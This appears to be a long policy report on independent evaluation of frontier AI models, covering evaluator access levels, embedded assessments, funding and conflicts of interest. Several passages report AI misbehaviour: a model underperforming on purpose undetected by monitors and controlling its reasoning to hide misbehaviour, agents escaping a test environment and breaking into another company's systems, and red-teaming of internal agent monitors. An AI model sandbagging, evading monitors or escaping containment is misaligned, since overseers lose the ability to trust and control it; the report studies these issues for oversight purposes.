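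A developer can remove both obstacles by giving the evaluator high-volume access, before release, to a version with fewer safeguards. The evaluator can then remove the safeguards one at a time. If the model writes the attack once the filters are off, the filters were blocking it. If it still refuses, but a version without refusal training complies, the refusal came from training. If that version tries and produces broken code, the model probably lacks the ability, although a better harness or prompt might have produced working code, or the model could have failed on purpose.

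Reasoning traces help with both doubts. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and an evaluator who can read the raw text may see the model misunderstand the flaw, or work out the attack and then decide not to share it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's finding that automated monitors caught 80 percent of bad behaviour on average when they could read an agent's reasoning and 52 percent when they couldn't.

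But a trace does not reliably reveal misbehavior. The same paper describes OpenAI's finding that its Astra model, when told to underperform, could do so without being caught by even specialized monitors. Astra is also better than an earlier OpenAI model at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at working without written reasoning. Traces may therefore become less informative as models improve.

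### Why queries may not be enough

In all these tests, evaluators send requests and read the responses, which is called black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares this to judging software without reading or changing its code. It argues that evaluators can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter. Black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks and backdoors, which depend on inputs that a normal test set doesn't contain. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

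Casper and colleagues also object that queries don't let an evaluator study a filter separately from the model behind it. This is a serious problem for an evaluator using a customer account, but much less serious when the developer lets evaluators switch the filters off.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that queries are the minimum access needed for an informative audit because they provide concrete evidence about the actual system, and the answers faithfully reflect how it would behave in practice. Queries also work whatever the system's internal design and carry less risk than deeper access. These are good reasons never to accept documents instead of testing. The argument doesn't conflict much with Casper and colleagues' conclusion, since queries can show that the model refuses but not what it could do if someone altered it.

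One way to find out is to train the model further, which is called fine-tuning. The evaluator might train it on a few hundred ordinary programming requests with helpful answers, none of which involves attacks, and then ask for the attack again. If the model now writes it, it already had the ability. If the evaluator had trained it on attacks instead, the training might have taught it the skill. For an open-weight model this distinction hardly matters, because any user could do the same training.

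Evaluators asked for this access early on. METR grew out of a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that tested GPT-4 before its 2023 release. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes a statement from the time, which said that reliably judging the model's risky capabilities would require testing the final version and letting ARC do its own fine-tuning.

An even deeper level of access includes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request. With these, an evaluator can use software to calculate, instead of guessing, which small changes to an input would most weaken a refusal. An evaluator can also build a probe, a simple program that looks for patterns in the activations. In the web server case, the evaluator could record activations when the model refuses tasks it is known to be able to do, and when it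 tries and fails at tasks beyond its ability. A probe that learns to distinguish the two might then show which the refused attack resembles.

The answer would still be uncertain because the probe might have learned something irrelevant, such as whether a request mentions crime. Charnock and Tlaie's team wrote in January 2026 that this depth of access had been most useful on open models and that no outside evaluator had piloted it on a closed one.

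An evaluator may find the quickest answer in the company's records, without using the model. A filter log could show that a request never reached the model, and test reports could show that the company's staff got a working attack from an earlier version. Casper and colleagues call access to such material "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, source code, training data and internal results.

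METR has had some access of this kind. For its review of a 2025 Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR received an unredacted copy, a draft internal review and written answers, and it interviewed key employees. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had five passages missing from the public version of another Anthropic report and answers to more than two dozen questions.

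An evaluator who reviews a company's records can find gaps in its reasoning, but the company still chooses which records to hand over. METR once had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. An evaluator needs to see the live systems to check such an assurance.

### What evaluators get in practice

AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum (Conrad Stosz and others), sets minimum conditions for a credible outside test. As Adan and colleagues summarize it, evaluators need at least open-ended queries and ideally access to model internals. They also need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results. The standard also recommends sharing relevant system prompts, training information, internal results and known vulnerabilities, and letting evaluators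 fine-tune the model if its users can.

Under AEF-1, access must be sufficient to assess the particular characteristic in question. This is sensible, because an evaluator who claims only that the public version refuses to write the attack needs much less than one who claims the model can't write it. But it leaves room for argument about what is sufficient. Charnock and colleagues therefore define three levels, which they match to the standards in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI:

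| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Standard in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries with refusals and filters removed, plus reasoning traces | System prompt, safeguards, outline of the company's own tests | Best practice |
| 2 | Also fine-tuning, word probabilities and filter responses | Also detailed test methods and settings | State of the art |
| 3 | Also activations, gradients and custom training methods | Also full test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More innovative |

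(Gradients show how small changes inside a model would change its output.)

They acknowledge that the matching is their own interpretation of a vague text. They think developers can clearly provide Level 2 access, because it is unlikely to create serious security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably deal with any that remain.

Outside evaluators often lack time more than access. The EU code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is enough time to run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but usually not to design a new test, build a harness for the model or repeat a failed run. An evaluator who ran into the web server refusal on Thursday might have to report it on Friday without an explanation.

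Deeper access can make up for some of the lost time. An evaluator who can read the probability the model gives to each possible next word can measure how close the model came to a different answer without repeating the question hundreds of times. But fine-tuning the model and studying its activations take longer than running queries, so an evaluator can do little of either in five days. A longer test also gives the developer more time to change the model, so the released version may differ from the one tested.

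### Why developers hold back

Criminals would want a model without safeguards, and an evaluator with poor security could let one leak. Details of how a model's safety filters work would help attackers get around them. Word probabilities can reveal parts of a model's architecture, and deeper access might let someone reconstruct some of the weights. An evaluator who works for several companies might also accidentally reveal one company's methods to another.

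Preparing access also takes staff time just before a release, when engineers have little to spare. Developers may fear embarrassment or lawsuits if an evaluator finds that a safeguard they advertised doesn't work. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers mostly have to accept this risk, because an assessment that could never find anything embarrassing would provide no assurance.

The security worries are legitimate, but other industries manage similar ones. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the hackers they hire to test their defences. The usual precautions include confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and logs of everything a visitor opens. A developer can also keep the weights on its own servers and let evaluators run their analyses there, so they can study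 the model's internals but not copy the model.

A more ambitious answer is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't look into. A test could work like this:

1. The developer loads its model into the enclave in encrypted form.
2. The evaluator checks a cryptographic certificate showing what software the enclave is running, then sends in its encrypted test questions.
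3. The enclave runs the test and releases only the results that both sides agreed to share.

NIST could test closed models without seeing their weights or showing developers its sealed questions. Its AI center is trying this approach through an agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy-preserving software.

The technology isn't ready for routine use with large models. Charnock and Tlaie's team say that such tools need to become more efficient and easier to operate, and that enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at once. The evaluator also has to know that the model in the enclave is the one customers will get. Even a perfect enclave protects only a test that someone has already designed, so it can't help an evaluator who doesn't yet know what to ask and might learn that by talking with an engineer.

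### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work in the developer's offices with nearly the same access to internal systems, staff and documents as an employee. The developer therefore doesn't have to send its secrets out. For the web server refusal, an embedded evaluator could check the filter log, ask the engineer who built the filter and run the version without it, all in a day.

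Embedded evaluators can also study risks that no test of the public model would reveal. Companies now use their own AI agents to write code and run experiments, sometimes with fewer safeguards than customers get, and the safety of this practice depends on who or what monitors the agents. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR described one as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is good evidence that a remote test would have missed it.

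The next assessment followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, went to OpenAI to investigate. They planned to stay two days but needed six. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries to examine, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents, at a cost of about $400,000. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, later wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

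Working on site evidently doesn't guarantee that evaluators get the access they need. The investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and about a tenth of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on a continuing basis. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock et al.) proposes a standard for judging such promises: evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the company should give a reason whenever it refuses a request. The paper also calls for continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. These should cover the monitoring of internal agents, the limits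 on what those agents can do, and whether the models pursue the goals their developers intended.

Anthropic has come fairly close to providing the access an outside evaluator needs. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the company announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Only METR has this level of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish.

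OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. On 16 November, the company announced agreements with four research groups, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It promised access to source code, training data, monitoring systems and researchers, but only "based on what each evaluation needs", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If they all work full time, that is about 100 weeks of work, compared with three weeks in METR's pilot at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR will run two assessments, but OpenAI acknowledges that their scope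 is narrower than METR proposed.

Critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches the team. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

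Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, doubts that the assessments are independent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators and the questions they will study but says the pledge remains unmet. This seems right, because someone who can talk only to employees on a list and can't read the company's messages does not have an employee's access. But Apollo's right to explain publicly what it was and wasn't allowed to see is valuable, because readers can then discount its conclusions where necessary.

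### Will insiders stay independent?

Evaluators who spend months in a developer's offices may come to see its problems as the developer does. They make friends, learn which questions annoy people and may begin to hope for a job. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) fear a broader problem, that the whole field will adopt the developers' idea of what evaluation is for. Embedded teams study the developer's models and internal controls. A hospital that buys the model has different questions, such as whether it works for the hospital's patients, which perhaps no one at the developer is asking.

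Supporters of embedding reply that inspectors already work on site in banking, nuclear power and meat production, and that rules can limit the danger. Senior American bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before taking paid work from certain banks they have examined. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction.

Some of these precautions protect the developer's secrets without protecting the evaluator's judgement. A ban on joining a rival company keeps secrets safe but does nothing about an evaluator who hopes to be hired by the company under review. An escort who sits in on interviews may prevent leaks but also discourage staff from speaking frankly. To address the hospital's question, other evaluators also need to keep testing from outside. Embedding is not worthwhile if companies use it as an excuse to reduce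 everyone else's access.

### Why universities are worse placed

Governments are better placed than most professors to negotiate for access. OpenAI and Anthropic have given NIST's AI center and UK AISI several versions of their filters, along with design details, known vulnerabilities and the scores the filters assign. A government office can also offer classified facilities and staff with security clearances, and companies have reason to stay on good terms with it.

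A university researcher is usually an ordinary customer, bound by terms of service that may forbid the requests a safety test requires. A doctoral student who asks for the web server attack in 3,000 different ways looks much like a criminal doing the same, and the company may suspend the account. The student then loses access to the model halfway through the study, and perhaps for unrelated work as well. Even researchers who never lose an account may avoid certain questions for fear of suspension.

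In 2024, Shayne Longpre and others called for a safe harbour to protect evaluators who probe models in good faith. To be useful, it has to cover both legal threats and account suspensions, because a promise not to sue doesn't help an evaluator who can no longer log in. Further work by Longpre and others in 2025 also supports outside scrutiny, and Charnock and Tlaie's team cite it to show that outsiders bring expertise and methods that can expose a company's blind spots.

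One objection to a safe harbour is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Brundage and colleagues accept this and want the protection to depend on following established good practice, with people still liable for real harm. Such conditions are reasonable if a small university group can meet them, but requiring costly security certification would exclude many of the people the safe harbour is meant to help.

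A safe harbour would protect the student from punishment, but it wouldn't provide a version of the model that doesn't refuse. To get one, universities still need the developer's cooperation or a partnership with a government institute. Otherwise they can use open-weight models, which allow every test, including the study of activations, though the findings may not apply to closed models.

### Who runs the tests

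Taking part in a government's tests doesn't necessarily give an evaluator access to the models. Adan and colleagues looked at who designed each of twelve African projects and who controlled the computing, data, money and model access it depended on. In four projects, outsiders controlled these resources and at least part of the design. In five, African teams led the design, but outsiders controlled the resources or the team ran no models. In the other three, African teams led the design and had at least partial control of the resources.

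Adan and colleagues consider only two of the twelve projects highly independent, namely Sunbird AI's speech recognition study and the South African project SAfriSenti. SAfriSenti used university hardware, some rented computing, and volunteers to label the data, so independence need not be very expensive. Hardware was not always the obstacle, either. A study led from Barcelona used ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries and ran on a single consumer graphics chip, but the African partners are credited with collecting images, not with design or analysis. None of the twelve projects documents access to an unreleased model or to the internals of a closed one.

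To see whether this pattern was limited to Africa, Adan and colleagues also examined three joint tests by the international network of government institutes, from November 2024 to July 2025. In every test, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. In the second, Singapore ran all the tests for ten languages on its own platform, while Kenya labelled and analysed the answers in Kiswahili. In the third, which Singapore and the UK led, Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but according to the reports, a lead institute ran them.

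National wealth doesn't fully explain the division. Canada has no documented role in running models in any of the three exercises, although it translated, labelled and analysed answers in Cantonese and Farsi. Australia ran its own tests in both later exercises. The records don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger part, so we can't assume that the leaders shut them out. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one strand of the work.

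In the Kiswahili tests, models sometimes attached a disclaimer to an answer and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway, so a careless scorer could have counted the answer as a refusal. In the third exercise, the software that judged the answers was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's evaluators were well placed to notice such mistakes in Kiswahili, but other institutes had built their scoring tools and ran the models they tested.

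## Who pays for independent evaluation, and can the money sway it?

Even with access to a frontier model, most outside evaluators can't afford to test it properly. Proper testing takes computing power, skilled staff and new tasks. It may also take a group of people whose performance can be compared with the model's, and rooms and networks secure enough for dangerous material. The big developers can easily pay for all this.

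### What the work costs

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of running benchmarks at the frontier rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. At the slower rate, a $1,000 run becomes a $9,000 run in two years. At the faster rate, it becomes a $324,000 run, so that rate surely can't last. The price of reaching any fixed level of performance fell quickly over the same period, so an evaluator studying only last year's abilities pays less every year, but one looking for new dangers has to test the newest models.

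Epoch AI is a research group that builds and runs benchmarks. The computing for its September 2026 FrontierMath Erdős runs cost more than $220,000 across all attempts. That single exercise in one subject cost the equivalent of about 2 percent of the annual budget of NIST's AI center, which also has to cover salaries.

Salaries are a separate problem. If an experienced engineer costs an employer $250,000 a year, which is a reasonable assumption, the center's whole budget would pay for 40 people and no computing. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that people with the right skills could easily earn more at private companies, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He wants to recruit them for temporary "tours of duty". This may well work, although some recruits may hope to join a developer afterwards.

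New tasks are expensive because experts have to write them. At a meeting in 2025, Epoch offered mathematicians $7,500 for each problem they wrote that OpenAI's o4-mini model failed to solve. Fifty such problems would cost $375,000 before anyone tested another model on them. The problems also become much less useful once models can solve them all.

Comparing AI systems with people can cost even more. An expert would need about 20 hours for the simulated corporate attack in the Kimi K3 tests, so hiring ten experts at $150 an hour would cost $30,000 for that task. A biology trial would need two groups of 320 people to detect a doubling of novices' success rate. Paying each participant $2,000 would cost $1.28 million, not including the laboratory and supplies.

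Secure facilities cost about the same whether an evaluator uses them once a year or every week. This favours large institutes and gives smaller ones a good reason to share facilities.

### What governments spend

Congress gave the center $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. If the cost of running frontier benchmarks only tripled each year, a flat budget paid for a ninth as many runs in the third year as in the first. The center also receives a tiny share of NIST's budget, which totals $1.85 billion for the year, including $55 million for AI, according to a letter from House members posted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

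The British government spends far more on its institute than the American government spends on its center. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts UK AISI's annual budget at about £66 million and says it received £240 million in 2025, which would last between three and four years at that rate. At $1.30 to the pound, £66 million is about $86 million. This fits the Associated Press' estimate that the American center has about one-eighth of its counterpart's budget. Transformer reports a smaller gap, with UK AISI having almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. On either account, the British institute has roughly twice as much money per employee, which it can spend on computing, contractors or better pay. It also gives some of its money away, for example through a £15 million fund it launched in July 2025 for research on keeping AI systems under control.

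Several people in Washington want to narrow the gap:

| Proposal for the center | Amount a year | Where it stood in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Current funding | $10 million | In force for fiscal 2026 |
| House bill H.R. 9363 | $20 million | Through committee, not yet passed by the House |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $28 million | Needs Congress to agree |
| Amendment to H.R. 9363 | $100 million | Withdrawn by its sponsor |

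Only the first figure in the table is actual funding. H.R. 9363 would write the center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorization sets an amount that Congress may spend, but the center gets none of it until Congress also passes an appropriations bill with money for it.

Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, thinks the center will eventually need closer to $100 million a year. He proposed that amount in committee but withdrew the proposal because he couldn't yet say exactly how much was needed. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported him. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the House had not voted on the bill by mid-September, although Obernolte hoped for a combined vote on several AI bills in December.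 Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January lapses. Democrats then take control of both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so a new version could well give the center more money.

NIST's budget slides from June 2026 list the $28 million request as an increase from $11.0 million, a slightly higher starting point than other accounts give. The same slides show funding for NIST's laboratory programs falling from about $844 million to about $729 million. The House's spending bill would cut it to $725 million, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The center could therefore gain staff while the measurement scientists around it lose their jobs, even though NIST's reputation for testing rests mostly on those scientists. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the Senate's version of the bill on 12 November, with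 a statement supporting AI research at NIST among other strategic fields.

Public money, like company money, can give an evaluator an interest in the result. NIST's stated purposes for the extra $17 million include "global adoption of American AI" and American "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". An institute that asks for money on these grounds has a financial reason to find American models better than Chinese ones. The center's reports on DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 contain enough results that go against this interest to suggest that it has resisted the pressure so far.

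### Grants, gifts and free credits

University evaluators depend partly on the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of academic computer science. The Trump administration wanted to cut the NSF by 57 percent for fiscal 2026, but lawmakers settled on $8.8 billion, down from $9.1 billion the year before, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. James (2026) calculates in *Overview of FY2027 CJS Appropriations* that the administration's 2027 request would cut the group of science agencies that includes the NSF and NASA by 31.3 percent. Congress may reject that too, but a professor who wants to hire an engineer for five years has to decide before knowing the outcome, so even a proposed cut can stop a project.

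Few universities can afford large amounts of computing, so in 2024 the NSF set up a shared supply, the pilot of the National AI Research Resource. Researchers apply for time on government supercomputers and for credits with commercial providers. Technology companies donated a substantial part of the supply, including chip time from Nvidia, cloud credits from Microsoft and up to $1 million in model credits from OpenAI, partly for research on safety and evaluation. A university group that gets its credits this way doesn't have to ask the company directly, but the company can still decide not to donate again.

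Developers also give credits directly to researchers. OpenAI's program has offered academics up to $1,000 each. In a study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents had a budget of $3,000 for each unpublished research question they attempted, so OpenAI's maximum grant would cover a third of one attempt. Small credits can pay for a pilot or a student's project, but not for the long tests from which outsiders learn most about the newest agents.

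Philanthropy fills some of the gap, mostly at nonprofits. In 2024 donors committed about $17 million to METR through the Audacious Project, a fund run by TED. That is more than the American government gives its own center in a year. Donors can usually act faster than Congress and don't sell AI models. But some of them have strong views about the dangers of AI, and a group that depends on them may find it easier to raise money for alarming results than for dull ones.

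### The FrontierMath case

In November 2024, Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Epoch kept nearly all of the problems off the internet. The best models at the time solved less than 2 percent of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved more than 25 percent, and people in the field treated this as one of the most impressive results of the year.

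On the same day, Epoch added a line to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support. The details came out in January 2025, after people complained. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could read the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalizing. OpenAI had promised not to train models on the material, but only verbally. Its contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems didn't know who was paying for them. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted that this was a mistake and that Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell its contributors.

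In April 2025 OpenAI released o3, and Epoch tested it. The model scored about 10 percent.

Several innocent explanations could explain the gap. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power, or an earlier set of 180 problems instead of the 290 in Epoch's test. OpenAI had described its 25 percent score as the result of very heavy computing, and its December chart included a lower figure close to Epoch's. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 on its own puzzles in December, said the model OpenAI released was different from the one it had tested.

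The choice of problems can't be the whole explanation. A score of 25.2 percent on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If the larger set contains all 180, o3 would still have scored 45 out of 290, or 15.5 percent, even if it had failed all 110 extra problems. Epoch's score was 10 percent, with a margin of about 3.5 points, so at least part of the gap must come from the model, the harness or the computing used.

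The best evidence suggests that OpenAI's money didn't bias Epoch's findings, since Epoch published a score less than half as high as OpenAI's headline figure. An evaluator trying to please its sponsor could have waited, or tried more generous settings until its score matched.

It is harder to tell whether reading the problems helped OpenAI. A developer can benefit from a benchmark without training on it, for example by learning which techniques the problems require or by picking whichever version of a model does best on them. The 50 held-out problems were a sensible precaution but a weak test of this. If a model solves about a quarter of the problems, its score on 50 of them has a margin of error of 12 percentage points either way, so only a very large unfair advantage would be visible. OpenAI could also read the questions in that set, though not the answers.

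The late disclosure clearly did harm, whatever the scores would otherwise have been. In December 2024, readers saw a remarkable result on an outside group's secret test, and they would have reacted more cautiously if they had known that OpenAI owned the test. Epoch has since made a real improvement at very little cost. It has published who owns the problems and who can see them, and when it built a harder tier of 50 problems, again with OpenAI's funding, it withheld 20 of them from OpenAI.

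### Conflict of interest without proof of bias

An evaluator has a conflict of interest when it could gain or lose from what it finds, and it is biased when its findings actually lean in one direction. Epoch had a serious conflict of interest over FrontierMath but no proven bias. It is easy to confuse the two, either by treating every sponsored result as false or by treating the lack of a proven falsehood as evidence that the money was harmless.

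Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a large consulting firm, raises the same issue. Kalkar and colleagues report that, after promising to host embedded evaluators in September 2026, Anthropic joined with Accenture to set up a full-service evaluation practice. They cite this as a case of a developer commissioning and paying for outside evaluation. Accenture also has a stake in Claude's sales. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to sell Claude to large firms, with about 30,000 Accenture staff to be trained in using it, so a damaging report on Claude would hurt a product that Accenture sells. This doesn't show that Accenture's evaluators will get anything wrong, and a firm of its size can supply staff that a small nonprofit can't. But a buyer should put more weight on an Accenture report that criticizes Claude than on one that praises it.

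METR doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations, though it does accept free access to models and free computing credits. It can therefore lose a developer's cooperation without losing its income, which is a considerable protection. Developers still have influence, because METR can't evaluate unreleased models unless they give it access.

There isn't enough data to measure how much payment sways AI evaluators, because few have tested the same model in the same way under different financial arrangements. The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Industrial plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from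 a central fund, and sent others to recheck some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy.

Under the usual system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit, even though the true level was often above it. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely pass a plant. The plants then polluted less, presumably because they could no longer buy a clean report.

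This is strong evidence that payment can corrupt measurement and that changing the arrangement can largely fix it, but weaker evidence for any single change, because the researchers made several at once. The rechecks may have mattered as much as the central fund. Rechecking is also much easier for chimney smoke than for a judgement about how dangerous a model is.

### Separating the payer from the evaluator

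Developers create the risks and make the profits, so Kalkar and colleagues think they should pay for evaluation, without choosing the evaluator. Their proposal works roughly like this:

1. A law requires developers to pay into a common fund in advance. Fees rise with the amount and difficulty of the testing a company's models need, on a sliding scale that spares small firms.
2. One body decides which evaluators are qualified. A separately governed administrator runs the fund, and neither developers nor evaluators help to govern it.
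3. Evaluators apply for a job by submitting a plan of the tests they would run. The administrator compares prices only among plans that are technically good enough.
4. An independent committee picks the evaluator. The developer can object if it can document a conflict of interest or a lack of expertise, but can't ask for someone more agreeable.
5. The administrator pays the evaluator in stages for following its plan. There is no bonus for a favourable result, nor for finding more faults.

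The fund would keep a reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the developers nor the original evaluators could veto its use. A second team's results are usually the best way to find out whether the first team's were biased.

A levy on developers would cost the industry little. If developers hypothetically had $100 billion in combined revenue, a levy of 0.1 percent would raise $100 million, which is the budget Obernolte has in mind for the center. The funding also wouldn't depend on a yearly vote in Congress.

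Kalkar and colleagues cite credit ratings as a warning. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate the securities they were selling. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, so agencies that wanted repeat business had a reason to be lenient. Investors relied on the ratings and lost heavily when the housing market collapsed.

Shopping around for an evaluator inflates ratings even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose a mediocre product has a 20 percent chance of getting a top grade from any one evaluator, because evaluators make mistakes. A company that can try three of them and publish the best result has about a 49 percent chance of a top grade (1 − 0.8³). Assigning the company one evaluator brings the chance back to 20 percent.

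AI evaluators face similar incentives to rating agencies, and in some respects their position is worse. A rating agency had many banks as customers, but an evaluator of frontier models has only a handful of possible clients, so losing one hurts more. Investors also found out within a few years which mortgages had gone bad, whereas if an evaluator wrongly concludes that a model can't help with a biological attack, the mistake may stay hidden for a long time because such attacks are rare. Banks needed ratings to sell their securities to many buyers, but developers can mostly sell a model without outside evaluation. If evaluation remains voluntary, an evaluator that developers dislike may get no work.

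Financial auditing is a more encouraging model for how the proposal would collect money, but not for how it would assign evaluators. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accountants who audit American public companies, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. By law, public companies and financial brokers fund the board, and the money doesn't appear to make it dependent on any one of them. But the levy pays for the inspectors, not the audits, and companies still choose and pay their own accountants.

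Precedents for assignment are weaker. Britain's financial regulator can appoint an expert to review a firm and make the firm pay, but it does this case by case and sometimes lets the firm appoint the expert. In 2010, after the financial crisis, the US Senate voted to have a public board assign rating agencies to certain securities. The final law only ordered a study of the idea, and no such system followed.

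A common fund could also put pressure on evaluators. They would no longer need to please developers, but they would need to please the fund's administrator, perhaps their only large customer. If a government could replace the administrator's leaders at will, the pressure might come from the government instead. Fees from developers could also bring demands for speed. Since 1992, pharmaceutical companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products, and the fees came with targets for how fast the agency should decide. AI developers, who often give evaluators about a week, would want similar targets. Kalkar and colleagues also have an interest in such a fund, since some of them work for organizations that promote or carry out independent evaluation and could benefit from it.

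Even so, the proposal is better than letting each developer hire its own examiner, and parts of it don't need a new law. Evaluators can publish who pays them and on what terms, and developers can agree in advance to accept whichever qualified team an outside committee sends. Universities might gain most from the plan's open grants for developing shared methods and bringing in new evaluators, which could pay for engineers and computing between federal budget fights.

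## How do independent results compare with developers' own?

Outsiders sometimes get less flattering results than developers when they test the same models. They would do so consistently if incentives badly distorted developers' evaluations. But outsiders have also confirmed some of developers' most alarming findings, and OpenAI has more than once exposed faults in tests that outsiders were still using.

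### What only a developer can do

Developers can test a model during training, with plenty of computing power and staff who know how the model works. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, includes tests that no outsider could have run.

OpenAI collected 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to AI agents. It replayed each task up to the last step, then let either Astra or the older GPT-5.6 Sol take over. An AI monitor looked for misbehaviour and graded how serious it was. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73. An outside evaluator with only 500 such tasks would expect about 0.3 serious flags from Astra and 0.7 from Sol, too few to tell the two models apart.

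OpenAI could also compare versions of Astra from different stages of training. Although it was unwelcome news for a launch, OpenAI published its finding that the model became better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, which could help it hide misbehaviour from monitors. OpenAI told the models to reason in a certain style, for example using only lower-case letters. In reasoning traces of about 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 61 percent of the time and Sol 16 percent.

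A developer, unlike NIST's AI center, can also act on what it finds. When OpenAI realized that its model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, it paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules.

### Where self-assessment goes wrong

The developer chooses the tests, the conditions and which results go into the summary, and it benefits when those results are good. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given the record of self-assessment in other industries. They add that public documents rarely give a test's exact conditions, or enough detail to rule out that the company softened or withheld bad results.

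Self-assessment can mislead even if everyone involved is honest. A team that expects a high score will look for a bug when the score is low, but may not look when the score is high. Every correction may be justified, but the remaining mistakes will still mostly inflate the score.

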